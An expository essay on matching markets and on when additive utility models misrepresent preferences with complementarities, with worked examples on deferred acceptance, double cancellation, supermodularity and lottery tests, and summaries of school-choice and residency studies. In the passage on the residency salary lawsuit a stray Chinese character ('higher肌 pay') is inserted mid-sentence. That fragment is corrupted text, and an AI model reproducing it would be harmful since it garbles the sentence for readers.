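# Additive preferences and complementarities in matching markets

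## Matching markets and the two kinds of combination

In a matching market, price alone does not determine who gets what. Markets for school places, hospital jobs and seats in university courses usually work this way. In his Nobel lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Market Design* (2012), the economist Alvin Roth contrasted such markets, where "you also have to be chosen", with the stock exchange, where a buyer of 100 shares needs nobody's approval. Stanford charges less than the tuition that would leave just enough applicants to fill the class, and picks among the people who would like to come.

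Anyone who studies or runs a matching market needs some account of what the participants want, and a common shortcut is to add up the values of the parts. A job is worth so much for its salary plus so much for its commute, and a course schedule is worth the sum of the values of its courses. Addition gives the wrong answer when the parts matter in combination, which economists call a complementarity. How much harm this does depends on whether the combination is among the features of a single match, such as a job's salary and commute, or among several matches, such as the courses in a schedule.

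New York City's public school admissions are a large matching market. Families list programs in order of preference, and the city considers those lists along with the number of seats and each program's priority groups, according to the city education department's guide, *The Match*. At most programs a random number decides among applicants of equal priority, while others rank applicants on academic records or auditions. American doctors get their first hospital jobs through a similar clearinghouse, the National Resident Matching Program (NRMP). In 2026, 48,050 applicants certified ranked lists for 44,344 positions, according to NRMP's *2026 Main Residency Match By the Numbers*. University course allocation differs from both because a student wants several courses at once. *Undergraduate Course Allocation through Competitive Markets* (2024) therefore models each student's preferences over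 whole schedules, which already account for meeting times and prerequisites.

A school place, a job or a course seat is an *object*. Its measurable properties, such as salary or test scores, are its *features*, and a set of objects held by one participant is a *bundle*. In one-to-one matching, each participant has one partner. Hospital hiring is many-to-one because a doctor takes one job but a hospital may fill ten. Course scheduling is bundle assignment, and students may have equal priority for some courses and be ranked for others.

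Only some of these markets use money. Roth's survey *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms* (2007) describes a model by Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford in which firms compete for workers by bidding up wages. When an employer posts a fixed wage, Roth treats it as part of the job description rather than as a price. Courses rarely have prices, and *Assigning Course Schedules* (2018) calls them one of the most widespread cases in which money cannot be used for allocation.

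### Deferred acceptance with three workers and three jobs

The standard procedure for such markets is deferred acceptance, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced and named in *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (2013; first published 1962). One side applies, and the other holds its best applications without committing to them until the applications stop.

Suppose three workers want jobs at three clinics, each with one post. The rankings below follow an example in Roth's survey, which uses men and women instead of workers and clinics.

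| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Mill | Harbour | Station |
| Jonas | Harbour | Mill | Station |
| Kemal | Harbour | Mill | Station |
| Harbour clinic | Ines | Jonas | Kemal |
| Mill clinic | Kemal | Ines | Jonas |
| Station clinic | Ines | Jonas | Kemal |

1. Ines applies to Mill, and Jonas and Kemal both apply to Harbour. Harbour holds Jonas and rejects Kemal.
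2. Kemal applies to Mill, which likes him better than Ines and rejects her.
3. Ines applies to Harbour, which now lets Jonas go.
4. Jonas applies to Mill, which keeps Kemal.
5. Jonas applies to Station, which has no other applicant. Nobody is left to apply, and the held applications become jobs: Ines at Harbour, Kemal at Mill, Jonas at Station.

The residency match works in much the same way. NRMP's *The Matching Algorithm* describes matches as tentative until the algorithm has processed every list. Until then, a preferred applicant can "bump" one who was matched earlier.

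The result is *stable*, meaning that no participant wants to leave it and no group would jointly abandon it to match with one another. Jonas would rather work at Harbour, but Harbour has Ines and prefers her. Gale and Shapley proved that the procedure always produces a stable matching. A worker who prefers another clinic has already applied there and been rejected, and a clinic rejects an acceptable applicant only for someone it likes better. It later replaces that person only with someone it likes even more, so it never prefers the rejected worker to the one it holds. The procedure must end because nobody applies to the same clinic twice.

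Stability also seems to matter in practice. Several regions of the British National Health Service set up clearinghouses for young doctors, each with its own algorithm. According to Roth, the unstable ones largely failed and the stable ones survived. The regions differed in other ways too, so Roth also cites laboratory experiments on the same question.

A matching is *Pareto-efficient* if no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If the clinics' preferences count along with the workers', every stable one-to-one matching under strict preferences is efficient. If only the workers' preferences count, the matching above is not efficient, because Ines and Kemal could swap jobs and each get a first choice while Jonas stayed at Station. But the resulting matching would not be stable, because Harbour prefers Jonas to Kemal and Jonas prefers Harbour to Station.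 Jonas's two unsuccessful applications kept Ines and Kemal from their first choices without benefiting him. This problem matters in school choice, where a priority may be an administrative rule rather than anyone's preference. In the seven-school setting of *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026), deferred acceptance also gives an outcome that is not Pareto-efficient.

A procedure is *strategy-proof* if no participant can gain by misreporting preferences. Deferred acceptance has this property for the side that applies, but immediate acceptance, which Boston's schools once used, does not. Under immediate acceptance, each school's admissions in every round are final. On the lists above, Mill would admit Ines in the first round while Harbour rejected Kemal. Mill would then be full, even though it ranks Kemal first, and he would end up at Station. He would have got Mill if he had falsely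 listed it as his first choice. Under deferred acceptance, he gets Mill with an honest list. New York advises families to list programs in their true order because "there is no better strategy", and this advice reflects the same property.

Roth proved that no procedure that always yields a stable matching can make honest reporting of preferences the best strategy for everyone on both sides. For example, with two workers and two clinics, each worker's favourite clinic may prefer the other worker. If the workers apply and everyone is honest, both workers get their favourite clinics. But a clinic can get the worker it prefers by falsely declaring the other worker unacceptable.

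### Rankings and intensities

The clinic example used only *ordinal* information, meaning which option a participant prefers. *Cardinal* information also includes how much they prefer it, which can matter a great deal when everyone wants the same thing.

Suppose three students all rank school A above B above C, and each school has one seat and no priorities. One student values the schools at 100, 90 and 0, and the other two value them at 100, 10 and 0. Because the three rankings are identical, deferred acceptance with a random tie-break gives each student a one-third chance at each school. The first student's expected value is about 63, and the others' is about 37 each. If the first student instead gets B for certain and the other two draw lots for A and C, the expected values rise to 90 and 50. All three students gain, but this improvement can't be identified from their rankings alone.

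Immediate acceptance can find it. The first student, who hardly minds getting B, does best to list B first and be sure of it, while the others gamble on A. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (2009) argues that the Boston procedure has this advantage in general, because it draws out how strongly families prefer one school to another, which deferred acceptance ignores. This information matters more when families agree on the ranking and schools have coarse priorities. The drawback, which Kemal ran into, is that families have to guess what others will do. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) describes another approach, which Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979. Everyone gets an equal budget of artificial currency to spend on chances at the objects, so people who care a lot about one object can spend their budget on it.

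It is hard to get accurate answers about how strongly people prefer one bundle to another. For this reason, *Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (2026) uses rankings of bundles instead. It proves that, for a class of valuations that excludes complementarities between objects, these rankings are enough to identify the random allocations that meet its standard of stability. Choosing a lottery that preserves everyone's utility may still require cardinal information.

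### Inside one object, or across several

Suppose a worker compares jobs by salary and commute, and scores a badly paid job far away at 0. Better pay alone would raise the score by 2, and a shorter commute alone would raise it by 3. Both together would raise it by 10 rather than 5, perhaps because the worker could then live on one income and be home in time for the children. This is a *feature complementarity*, which means that two features of one object are worth more together than the sum of what each adds alone.

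An *object complementarity* has the same arithmetic but applies to separate objects or separate people. A student may want a laboratory course only if she also gets the lectures that go with it. Two doctors who are married to each other may each want a job in Chicago only if the other gets one there too. A firm may want to hire a whole team but not half of it. Iwase, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Stable Matchings under Complementarities and Preference Misalignment*, give an example from transport, where a trip is possible only if the traveller secures every segment of the route.

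Deferred acceptance handles the first kind without any adjustment. The worker with the unusual taste for salary and commute together still has to rank four sorts of job: well paid and near, badly paid and near, well paid and far, badly paid and far. That order would be the same if the best job scored 5 instead of 10, so here the complementarity does not affect the list. In other cases it does change the order, and the clearinghouse receives a different list. Gale and Shapley's proof covers every possible set of strict rankings of single partners, whatever the reasons behind them, so feature complementarities alone never destroy stability in one-to-one matching. In the school experiment mentioned above, each school's value was a sum of 10 points for living in the walking zone, 10 to 40 for the school itself and a further term, but the matching used only the resulting order. A formula full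 of interactions that produced the same order would have led to the same matching.

Object complementarities can leave a market with no stable matching, because the usual proof that one exists relies on a clinic never regretting a rejection. Suppose a clinic wants a surgeon and an anaesthetist together and has no use for either alone. It rejects a surgeon who applies first, then wants the surgeon back when an anaesthetist applies two rounds later. Iwase and colleagues allow for this by letting rejected proposals be made again, but in some markets there is no stable matching for the process to reach. Huang (2022), in *Two-sided matching with firms' complementary preferences*, constructs such a market with only three firms and three workers. Both papers also give conditions under which a stable matching does exist, so the risk depends on the pattern of complementarities.

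Holding several objects does not by itself prevent a stable matching. A hospital with ten posts may rank doctors the same way whoever else is on its staff. Roth's survey shows that such a hospital can be treated as ten one-post hospitals with the same ranking, so stable matchings still exist. *Course Allocation with Credits via Stable Matching* (2025) notes that deferred acceptance also finds stable assignments of students to courses if every course carries the same number of credits. Unequal credits can make a student's demand for one course depend on getting another, even when the student has no special taste for the pair. Suppose a student with a six-credit limit most wants two three-credit courses, but prefers one six-credit course to either small one alone. If one of the small courses fills up, the student drops the other for the six-credit course.

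Couples are the most visible case in practice. The NRMP's *Couples in the Match* explains that two applicants can link their lists into a ranking of pairs of programs, usually to end up in the same area. Individual lists could not express what these couples want. In 2026, 1,258 couples linked their lists, or roughly one applicant in twenty.

Feature complementarities cause problems earlier, when someone other than the participant works out the ranking. Aldridge (2026), in *Multi-Dimensional Matching in Market Design*, proposes that families report how much they care about each feature, say 8 out of 10 for mathematics and 5 for arts, and that a formula multiply these weights by each school's scores and add up the results. Families can give five weights more easily than values for a hundred schools. But adding would misrank jobs for the worker who gains 2 from better pay, 3 from a shorter commute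 and 10 from both. If a badly paid, distant job with free housing is worth 7 to this worker, the worker would rank it below the well-paid nearby job. A formula that adds the separate gains scores the well-paid nearby job at only 5 and puts the housing job first. Deferred acceptance would still return a matching that is stable for the computed lists, but those lists misstate this worker's preferences.

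## What additive separability claims and how to test it

The formula that wrongly put the free-housing job first relied on *additive separability*, the assumption that the value of a whole equals a sum of terms, each depending on one part only. For a job x with features x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, it means that

U(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

Here u₁ might be the value of the salary and u₂ the value of the commute. These functions can have any shape. A raise from 30,000 to 40,000 may add more value than a raise from 130,000 to 140,000, as long as the value of each raise doesn't depend on the commute. The formula also covers bundles if each xᵢ records whether a student has course i. The value of a schedule is then the sum of the values of its courses.

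The *linear feature model* is stricter. Each term is a personal weight times the feature's number, so U(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, and both raises must add the same amount. Aldridge's formula for schools has this form. A worker who values each extra thousand less as pay rises violates the linear model even with no complementarities, and measuring salary on a different scale, such as its logarithm, may make the model fit. If every feature has only two levels, the two models are equivalent, because a straight line can pass through any two points.

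An additive formula is appealing because it requires fewer numbers and easier questions. In an exercise from Fishburn's *Utility Theory for Decision Making* (1970), ten features with ten levels each make ten billion possible options, but an additive formula needs only 100 numbers. Abdellaoui and Gonzales point out in *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (2013) that people can readily compare two computers that differ only in brand, but have much more trouble when the processor, screen, memory and price all differ. Fishburn warns, however, that additive utilities may not exist where an analyst would like to use them.

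If an analyst has already measured the worth of each feature by other means, additivity is a claim about those particular numbers. If the analyst has only a ranking, additivity means that *some* set of numbers exists whose sums reproduce it. This is a much weaker claim, and many complementarities are compatible with it. In *A Model of Riskless Choice*, which describes an experiment where people imagined themselves as employers choosing between job applicants, Adams and Fagot (1956) complain that discussions of utility often confuse the two claims.

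### Rankings that a sum can reproduce

Take again the worker who gains 2 from better pay, 3 from a shorter commute and 10 from both.

| Salary | Commute | Worker's value | Sum of separate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Long | 0 | 0 |
| High | Long | 2 | 2 |
| Low | Short | 3 | 3 |
| High | Short | 10 | 5 |

The sum undervalues the best job by half, but the order is the same in both columns. If only these four jobs are available, a clearinghouse that uses only rankings gets the correct list from the additive formula.

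Another case is a job whose value is a salary score times a commute score, each running from 1 to 3. Improving the commute by one step adds 1 to the value of the worst-paid job and 3 to that of the best-paid, so the features are complementary. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and taking logarithms preserves the order of positive numbers. Adding the logs of the two scores therefore ranks jobs the same way as multiplying the scores, so the ranking is additive.

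The scores have to be positive. If the worst commute scored 0, every job with that commute would be worth 0 whatever it paid. The worker would then care about pay in some jobs but not in others, which no sum can reproduce.

### Preferential independence

Preferences satisfy *preferential independence* if the ranking of two options that share a feature stays the same when that feature changes in the same way for both. With two features, (x₁, x₂) is at least as good as (y₁, x₂) exactly when (x₁, y₂) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂). Every additive preference has this property because the term for the shared feature cancels from both sides of the comparison.

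In Fishburn's counterexample, a person prefers steak tonight if chicken is planned for tomorrow, but chicken tonight if steak is planned for tomorrow. In Adams and Fagot's, a right shoe goes better with a left shoe than with a left glove, but a right glove does not. The student who wants a laboratory course only with its lectures has the same kind of preference, so no list of course values can reproduce her ranking of schedules.

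A short commute matters for an office job but not for a remote one. An additive utility would need u(short) to be greater than u(long) to rank the office jobs, and equal to it to rank the remote jobs. Taking logarithms or otherwise rescaling the total cannot remove this contradiction, because rescaling does not change the order of the jobs.

A form that allows no ties could hide this failure, since the worker has to list one of two equally good remote jobs first and might happen to pick the one with the shorter commute. Comparing jobs that also differ in salary would reveal it. The worker might give up a small raise for a short commute in an office job but take the raise in a remote job, so the ranking of salary and commute *together* depends on where the work is done. With three or more features, additivity therefore requires independence for groups of features as well as for single ones.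 In this example, the analyst may be able to avoid the problem by recording the worker's actual travel time, which is zero for a remote job.

### Double cancellation

Independence is not enough to guarantee an additive ranking. Suppose jobs have three salary levels and three commute levels, with 3 the best in both, and write 23 for a job with salary level 2 and commute level 3. A worker ranks the nine jobs like this:

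| | Commute 1 | Commute 2 | Commute 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary 3 | 5th | 3rd | 1st |
| Salary 2 | 8th | 4th | 2nd |
| Salary 1 | 9th | 7th | 6th |

Independence holds because better pay always improves a job, and so does a better commute. Let s₁, s₂ and s₃ be the values of the salary levels, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ the values of the commute levels.

1. The worker prefers 12 to 21, so s₁ + c₂ > s₂ + c₁.
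2. The worker prefers 23 to 32, so s₂ + c₃ > s₃ + c₂.
3. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling s₂ and c₂ leaves s₁ + c₃ > s₃ + c₁, so 13 should come above 31.

But the worker ranks 31 fifth and 13 sixth. This is not irrational. Perhaps the lowest salary forces the worker to take a second job, which uses up the time that the best commute would save.

This worker breaks a rule called *double cancellation*. If (x₁, x₂) is at least as good as (y₁, y₂), and (y₁, z₂) is at least as good as (z₁, x₂), then (x₁, z₂) must be at least as good as (z₁, y₂). Adams and Fagot derive the rule by the same addition and give a nearly identical example of a ranking that breaks it.

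They also state that if there are two features and one has only two levels, any consistent ranking that satisfies independence is additive. The ranking of the four salary and commute jobs therefore had to be additive, however large the bonus for having both improvements, because each was also an improvement on its own. If both features have three levels, the ranking must also satisfy double cancellation, and the three conditions together are then enough.

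Fishburn gives the exact condition for a finite set. It applies to any two lists of options that have the same length and in which each feature level appears as often in one list as in the other. Any additive formula gives two such lists the same total, so the options in one list cannot all be at least as good as their counterparts in the other, with at least one strictly better. Double cancellation is this condition for lists of three. Larger sets need longer lists, and Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes showed in 1958 that no fixed length is enough for all finite sets.

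An analyst doesn't have to check all these chains. Each comparison in a ranking is a linear inequality in the unknown values, as in the three steps above, and the ranking is additive if one set of values satisfies all the inequalities. A computer can search for such values directly. Fishburn's proof uses a theorem of linear algebra that either such values exist or some combination of the inequalities adds up to a contradiction.

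It is hard to tell by looking at a formula whether it will pass. Fishburn takes x₁ from 1, 2 and 3 and x₂ from 1, 3 and 5, and sets the value of (x₁, x₂) to x₁x₂ + x₁^(x₂). Like the simple product, this formula rises with both features. The options (2, 1) and (1, 3) are both worth 4, and (1, 5) and (3, 1) are both worth 6. An additive ranking with these two ties would also have to tie (2, 5) with (3, 3), but the formula gives them values of 42 and 36, so its ranking is not additive.

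### Three or more features

The tests become simpler when features vary finely enough. Debreu (2013; first published 1960), in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory*, and Duncan Luce and John Tukey, in a 1964 paper, gave conditions under which a short list of tests guarantees an additive utility. Debreu's conditions rely on continuity. Luce and Tukey's are algebraic and require, among other things, that a change in one feature can offset a change in another. As Fishburn restates the results, under either set of conditions a consistent ranking by two features is additive if it passes independence and double cancellation. With three or more features that matter, independence for every group of features is enough.

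Double cancellation is no longer needed as a separate condition when there is a third feature, because that feature can be used to measure differences in the others. Suppose jobs also differ in holiday, and a worker, like the one above, prefers 12 to 21 and 23 to 32, but also satisfies independence for every pair of features. Suppose too that this worker is indifferent between commute 1 with a certain long holiday and commute 2 with a short one.

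1. With a long holiday in both jobs, 12 is better than 21. But 21 with the long holiday is exactly as good as 22 with the short one. So at commute 2, salary 1 with the long holiday is better than salary 2 with the short one.
2. By independence, the same is true at commute 3, so 13 with the long holiday is better than 23 with the short one.
3. With the short holiday in both jobs, 23 is better than 32. And 32 with the short holiday is exactly as good as 31 with the long one.
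4. So 13 is better than 31 when both have the long holiday, and by independence also when both have any other holiday.

The argument works only if some job offers a holiday of exactly the right length. A short list of jobs may not include one, so finite sets can require the longer tests even when jobs have many features.

The theorems also show that when features vary finely, the functions u₁ to uₙ are unique except for a common unit and a separate zero point for each feature. Choices between whole jobs then reveal how large one salary step is compared with another, or with a step in the commute. In a small finite set, the numbers may be almost arbitrary. For example, gains of 1 and 100 would reproduce the order of the four jobs just as well as gains of 2 and 3.

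### Why a ranking rarely reveals complementarity

Economists usually formalise complementarity as *supermodularity*. For the four jobs, this means that the best and worst jobs together are worth at least as much as the two mixed ones, which holds because 10 + 0 is more than 2 + 3. In general, any two options can be recombined into one with the better level of each feature and one with the worse level of each. A utility is supermodular if the new pair is always worth at least as much in total as the original pair.

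Supermodularity is a property of the utility numbers, and it places hardly any restriction on the ranking. Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, proved that if the set of feature combinations is finite and improving any feature always makes an option strictly better, some supermodular utility fits the ranking. One such utility gives the worst option the value 2, the next 4, the next 8, and so on, doubling each time. If each of two options is better than the other on some feature, the option that combines their best features ranks above both. It is therefore worth at least twice as much as either, and so at least as much as the two together.

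Assigning values of −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on, again starting from the worst option, instead makes the features look like substitutes. Utilities of both kinds represent the nine-job ranking, even though no sum of feature values does. Additivity and complementarity are therefore separate questions, and if a worker always wants more of everything, we can use their ranking to test only for additivity.

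Rankings with ties can sometimes answer the second question as well. Suppose a worker is happy with either high pay or a short commute and gains nothing from having both, so that the values are 0, 1, 1 and 1. Any numbers that fit this ranking give three jobs the same value and the fourth a lower one, so the job with both advantages and the job with neither are together always worth less than the two mixed jobs. This ranking violates *quasisupermodularity*, a condition that Paul Milgrom and Chris Shannon introduced in 1994. It requires, for example, that if high pay is an improvement when the commute is long, it is also an improvement when the commute is short. The published version of *Supermodularity and preferences* (Chambers and Echenique, 2009) concludes that for rankings in which more is never worse, this condition captures everything that supermodularity implies. *Infinite supermodularity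 and preferences* extends the result to a much stronger form of complementarity, which also fits any complete ranking in which more is always strictly better.

Supermodularity has consequences when the sizes of the numbers matter and not only their order. Chambers and Echenique's example is Gary Becker's 1973 model of marriage, in which each couple produces a surplus that the partners can divide. Suppose two tall people produce 10 together, two short people produce 0, and the two kinds of mixed couple produce 2 and 3. Pairing tall with tall and short with short gives a total of 10, against 5 for the mixed couples. If the tall couple produced 4 instead of 10, the mixed couples would have the higher total, 5 against 4, although the four possible couples would still rank in the same order.

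### The lottery test

Lotteries are one way to measure utilities. A researcher can offer a worker two tickets. The first gives an even chance of the best job, with high pay and a short commute, or the worst, with low pay and a long commute. The second gives an even chance of a job with high pay and a long commute or one with low pay and a short commute. Both tickets offer a 50% chance of high pay and a 50% chance of a short commute, so they differ only in whether the good features come together.

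A worker with additive utility is indifferent between the two tickets, because the expected utility of each is half the sum of the four feature values. This indifference is called *additive independence*. A worker who values the four jobs at 0, 2, 2 and 10 is not indifferent, because the ticket for the best or worst job is worth 5 and the ticket for the mixed jobs is worth 2.

Fishburn proved that if a person maximises expected utility and every combination of features is possible, their utility is additive exactly when they are indifferent between the two tickets in every one of these even-chance comparisons. The economists Meyer and Strulovici state the more general principle behind this test, which is that the expected value of an additive function depends only on the probability distribution of each feature taken separately.

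Expected utility fixes the numbers except for their unit and zero point, so an analyst can no longer make them additive with a transformation such as taking logarithms. Suppose a worker's utility is the product of salary and commute scores, each either 1 or 3. An even chance of the best or worst job is worth (9 + 1)/2 = 5, while either mixed job is worth 3, so the worker fails the lottery test even though their ranking of jobs is additive. Adams and Fagot had warned that a utility scale from ordinary choices need not match one from choices under risk.

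Von Winterfeldt (1976), in *Experimental Tests of Independence Assumptions for Risky Multiattribute Preferences*, calls the test marginality and credits the term to Raiffa (1969), in *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives*. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa called it additive independence. In an experiment that von Winterfeldt ran in 1971, people's choices between apartments fitted an additive model when no risk was involved, but their choices between gambles over the same apartments systematically violated marginality. A 1974 study by Delbeke and Fauville, which included combinations of job types and salaries, found some similar violations, though it had few subjects.

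Von Winterfeldt's 1976 experiment used gambles for quantities of gasoline and ground beef. Subjects tended to prefer the balanced gamble to the one with extreme outcomes, whether they answered with choices, ratings or cash values. A taste for combinations would produce the opposite preference. *Risk Preferences for Gains and Losses in Multiple Objective Decision Making* reports the same tendency in an experiment with risky job offers, described by a change in salary and a change in the type of work.

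These results probably reflect a dislike of risk as much as how features combine. Suppose a worker scores the four jobs at 0, 5, 5 and 10, which is additive, but has a utility equal to the square root of the score. The mixed ticket then has an expected utility of about 2.2 and the all-or-nothing ticket about 1.6. A failed lottery test shows that adding utilities will give wrong answers about lotteries, but not why. A dislike of risk could also hide a complementarity by offsetting its effect.

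A good statistical fit does not show that preferences are additive either. Von Winterfeldt reports that in experiments without risk, additive scores usually had correlations above 0.8 with people's overall judgments, and often above 0.9. But as Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan argued in 1974, additive models approximate non-additive preferences very well when more of each feature is always better and the judgments contain some error. An additive model can therefore predict most choices and still be wrong about a worker who wants two features together.

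### Which reports go wrong

None of these failures affects a participant who ranks the objects directly, but feature weights can produce a wrong ranking, depending on where they come from. Adding the separate gains wrongly put the free-housing job first. Weights of 4 for pay, 5 for the commute and 7 for housing would rank that job and the four salary and commute jobs correctly, because pay and commute together would score 9. An analyst could find such weights by fitting them to the worker's past rankings. A mechanism that relied on the worker's reports of what each improvement is worth on its own would not find them, even if every report were honest.

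No set of weights can correctly reproduce the ranking of the office and remote jobs, or the nine-job ranking. An additive formula will misrank at least one pair of jobs, whether its weights come from a questionnaire or a statistical model. The mistake matters only when the worker could get both jobs in that pair.

Assuming additivity is riskiest when participants report how strongly they prefer each option, because additive scores can rank the options correctly and still lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a mechanism can give the first worker either the badly paid nearby job for certain or an even chance of the best and worst jobs. With additive scores of 0, 2, 3 and 5, the certain job is worth 3 and the gamble 2.5, so the mechanism would choose the certain job. By the worker's own values, the gamble is worth 5, which is more than the certain job.

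## Additive feature models in studies of schools and jobs

Economists who study schools and jobs usually infer the value of each feature from people's choices. Their standard tool is the *random-utility model*, which divides the value of an option into a part that the analyst can explain and a part that the analyst can't observe. For student i and school j, a typical version is

Uᵢⱼ = δⱼ + wᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + … + wᵢₙxⱼₙ − dᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

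The school effect δⱼ covers whatever makes school j attractive to everyone, such as a good reputation. The x terms are measured features, such as test scores, and the w terms are the student's weights on them. A greater distance dᵢⱼ from home makes the school less attractive. The error term εᵢⱼ is the student's own liking for the school for reasons missing from the data. Studies of jobs usually replace distance with pay, which has a plus sign. Apart from the error term, this is the linear feature model with weights that can differ from person to person.

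To estimate the weights, the analyst assumes a distribution for the errors and finds the weights that best account for the observed choices. Suppose two schools differ only in that one has better test scores and is two miles further away. If half of the families prefer each school, the better scores are worth two miles of travel to a typical family. If 70% prefer the distant school, the scores are worth more than two miles, and the assumed spread of the errors determines how much more. The analyst can thus convert rankings into intensities of preference, measured in miles or dollars. This conversion requires additivity, because an extra mile must lower a school's value to a family by the same amount at every school.

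### High school choices in New York

In 2003, New York City began assigning high school places by deferred acceptance. Under the old system, students could list only five programs, and some got several offers while others got none. The city placed 37% of students itself. These students had listed programs about 5 miles from home on average, but the city sent them to schools less than 2 miles away. In the first year of the new system, the share of students placed by the city fell to 11%, but the average distance to the assigned school rose from 3.4 to 4.1 miles. To find out whether students were better off, economists had to measure how much travel a preferred school was worth to them.

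The study used the ranked lists of 69,907 applicants, which contained 542,666 choices among 497 programs. It treated the lists as honest, which is reasonable under deferred acceptance, although applicants could list only twelve programs and a fifth of them listed all twelve. The model described each program mainly by four features: the share of students with high maths scores, the share with subsidised lunches, the share who were white, and the size of the ninth grade. The weights on these features could vary with a student's characteristics, such as earlier maths scores, and at random.

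In the main version of the model, a program's value fell by about 0.7 miles for every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of students on subsidised lunch, before adjustments for the student's own characteristics. Students with better maths scores cared more about a school's maths results. A hundred more ninth-graders lowered a program's value by only 0.1 miles on average, but the random part of the weight on size had a standard deviation of about 1.3 miles, so many students preferred larger schools and many others preferred smaller ones.

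The error term had a standard deviation of 7.9 miles. If the explained part of one program's value is five miles higher than another's, about a third of students will still prefer the other program.

The economists then compared whole assignments. Sending students to the nearest school with room was worth 19.0 miles less per student than the assignment with the highest possible total value. Deferred acceptance closed about 80% of this gap. It beat the old system by at least 8.5 miles per student, even if everyone had used the best possible strategy under the old rules. No change to the algorithm could add more than 3.7 miles per student, and the best stable matching for students would add only 0.1.

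Feature complementarities may cause less error here than the additive formula would lead one to expect. If every family placed extra value on the combination of small size and strong maths results, programs with both features would get a higher program effect δⱼ. The weights on size and maths would be misleading, but the programs' total values could still be right. The welfare calculation also used each student's own list, so a program that a student ranked third had to have the third-highest value for that student.

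A program effect can't capture a combination of features that only some families want, or one that involves distance, which differs between families. For example, a long trip may be worse when a school also has late sports practice. The additive formula is also riskier for a proposed school, because no family has ranked it yet and the analyst must rely on its features alone.

### What medical residents would pay for

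Agarwal (2015), in *An Empirical Model of the Medical Match*, estimated the preferences of American family medicine residents without any ranked lists, which the clearinghouse keeps confidential. The data covered about 430 programs and 3,000 residents a year from 2003 to 2010, and showed only who trained where. In the model, a resident's utility was a weighted sum of program features and salary, plus an unobserved program quality, with no separate error term for each resident-program pair. All programs ranked residents in the same order, by a score based on their medical school and an unobserved measure of skill.

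The estimation works by simulating the match:

1. Choose trial weights and draw the unobserved qualities at random.
2. Let the resident with the highest score take their favourite program, then let the next resident choose among the posts that remain, and so on.
3. Compare the simulated matches with the real ones, for example on whether residents from prestigious medical schools go to large hospitals.
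4. Adjust the weights and repeat until the two are as close as possible.

Sorting between schools and hospitals is not enough to identify the weights. Residents from prestigious schools may end up at large hospitals because programs care a lot about prestige or because residents care a lot about size. To separate these explanations, Agarwal also compared residents within the same program. In a stable match they should have similar overall skill, so if their schools vary widely in prestige, prestige must be a poor guide to skill.

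Agarwal converted the weights into dollars by dividing them by the weight on salary. The table gives some of the results, with standard errors in brackets. Case mix measures the range of diagnoses that a resident sees.

| What the resident gets | Salaries taken as given | Salaries corrected with an instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix one standard deviation higher | $4,800 (900) | $35,400 (23,100) |
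| Number of beds one standard deviation higher | $6,900 (1,200) | $20,400 (13,800) |
| A program in the state of their medical school | $9,800 (1,400) | $45,300 (29,600) |

The correction addresses the possibility that programs with unobserved advantages also pay more. It uses Medicare's payments to competing hospitals, which affect local salaries but probably not how much residents like a program. The corrected figures are much larger and very imprecise. Salaries averaged about $47,000 with a standard deviation of only $3,000, so the data contain little information about how residents respond to pay. When the estimated weight on salary is close to zero, dividing by it gives every other feature a large dollar value.

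These dollar values are relevant to a 2002 lawsuit in which former residents argued that the match kept their salaries down. They pointed to the higher肌 pay of physician assistants, whose median salary was $86,000 by 2010. Agarwal argued that residents would pay an "implicit tuition" in any competitive market, because they would accept lower salaries at better programs and accreditation rules limit how many posts those programs can add. Agarwal estimated that even without a match, this would keep salaries an average of at least $23,000 below the value of residents' work.

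In the 2014 version of the paper, Agarwal also used the model to forecast the effects of policy and found that financial incentives would raise the quality of residents in rural programs but not their number. This makes sense if most rural posts fill anyway, because better pay then mainly changes who gets them. Agarwal (2017) explains that a forecast has to account for how a policy re-sorts everyone in the market.

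To guarantee a stable match, the study excludes object complementarities. It assumes that programs do not care which residents they hire together, and it counts couples as single applicants. It also excludes feature complementarities, so the value of a hospital's size does not depend on its case mix or salary. Agarwal's simulations suggest that moderate errors in some other assumptions, such as ignoring a resident's personal fit with a program, would have little effect on the estimates of residents' preferences.

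### Experiments that put a price on working conditions

People's actual jobs are imperfect evidence of what they want, because employers also choose whom to hire, and a job with flexible hours may have other attractions that the analyst can't see. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking people to choose between hypothetical jobs.

Wiswall and Zafar (2016), in *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, showed undergraduates sets of hypothetical jobs and asked how likely they would be to choose each one. On average, the students would give up 5.1% of their earnings for the option of working part-time, and 2.8% for a one-percentage-point reduction in the chance of dismissal. Women would give up 7.3% for the part-time option and men 1%. Men would give up 3.4% for one more percentage point of annual earnings growth, and women 0.6%, which was not statistically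 different from zero. The students were a high-ability group, so these estimates may not apply to other workers. In the published version, Wiswall and Zafar (2018) report that the students' preferences were related to the jobs they held four years after graduation.

If the part-time option is always worth 5.1% of earnings, it is worth $2,550 to someone earning $50,000 and $5,100 to someone earning $100,000, so pay and the part-time option are complements when measured in dollars. A formula that uses the logarithm of pay can still be additive, like the one for multiplied scores in the previous section.

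In *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023) used similar experiments to price a broad set of job characteristics, and checked the results against actual job choices. They found that accounting for working conditions often widens pay gaps by race, age and education. Such comparisons depend on the value of a whole package of conditions. Adding up separate prices overstates that value when the conditions are substitutes. For example, someone who can already work from home may get little extra benefit from flexible hours.

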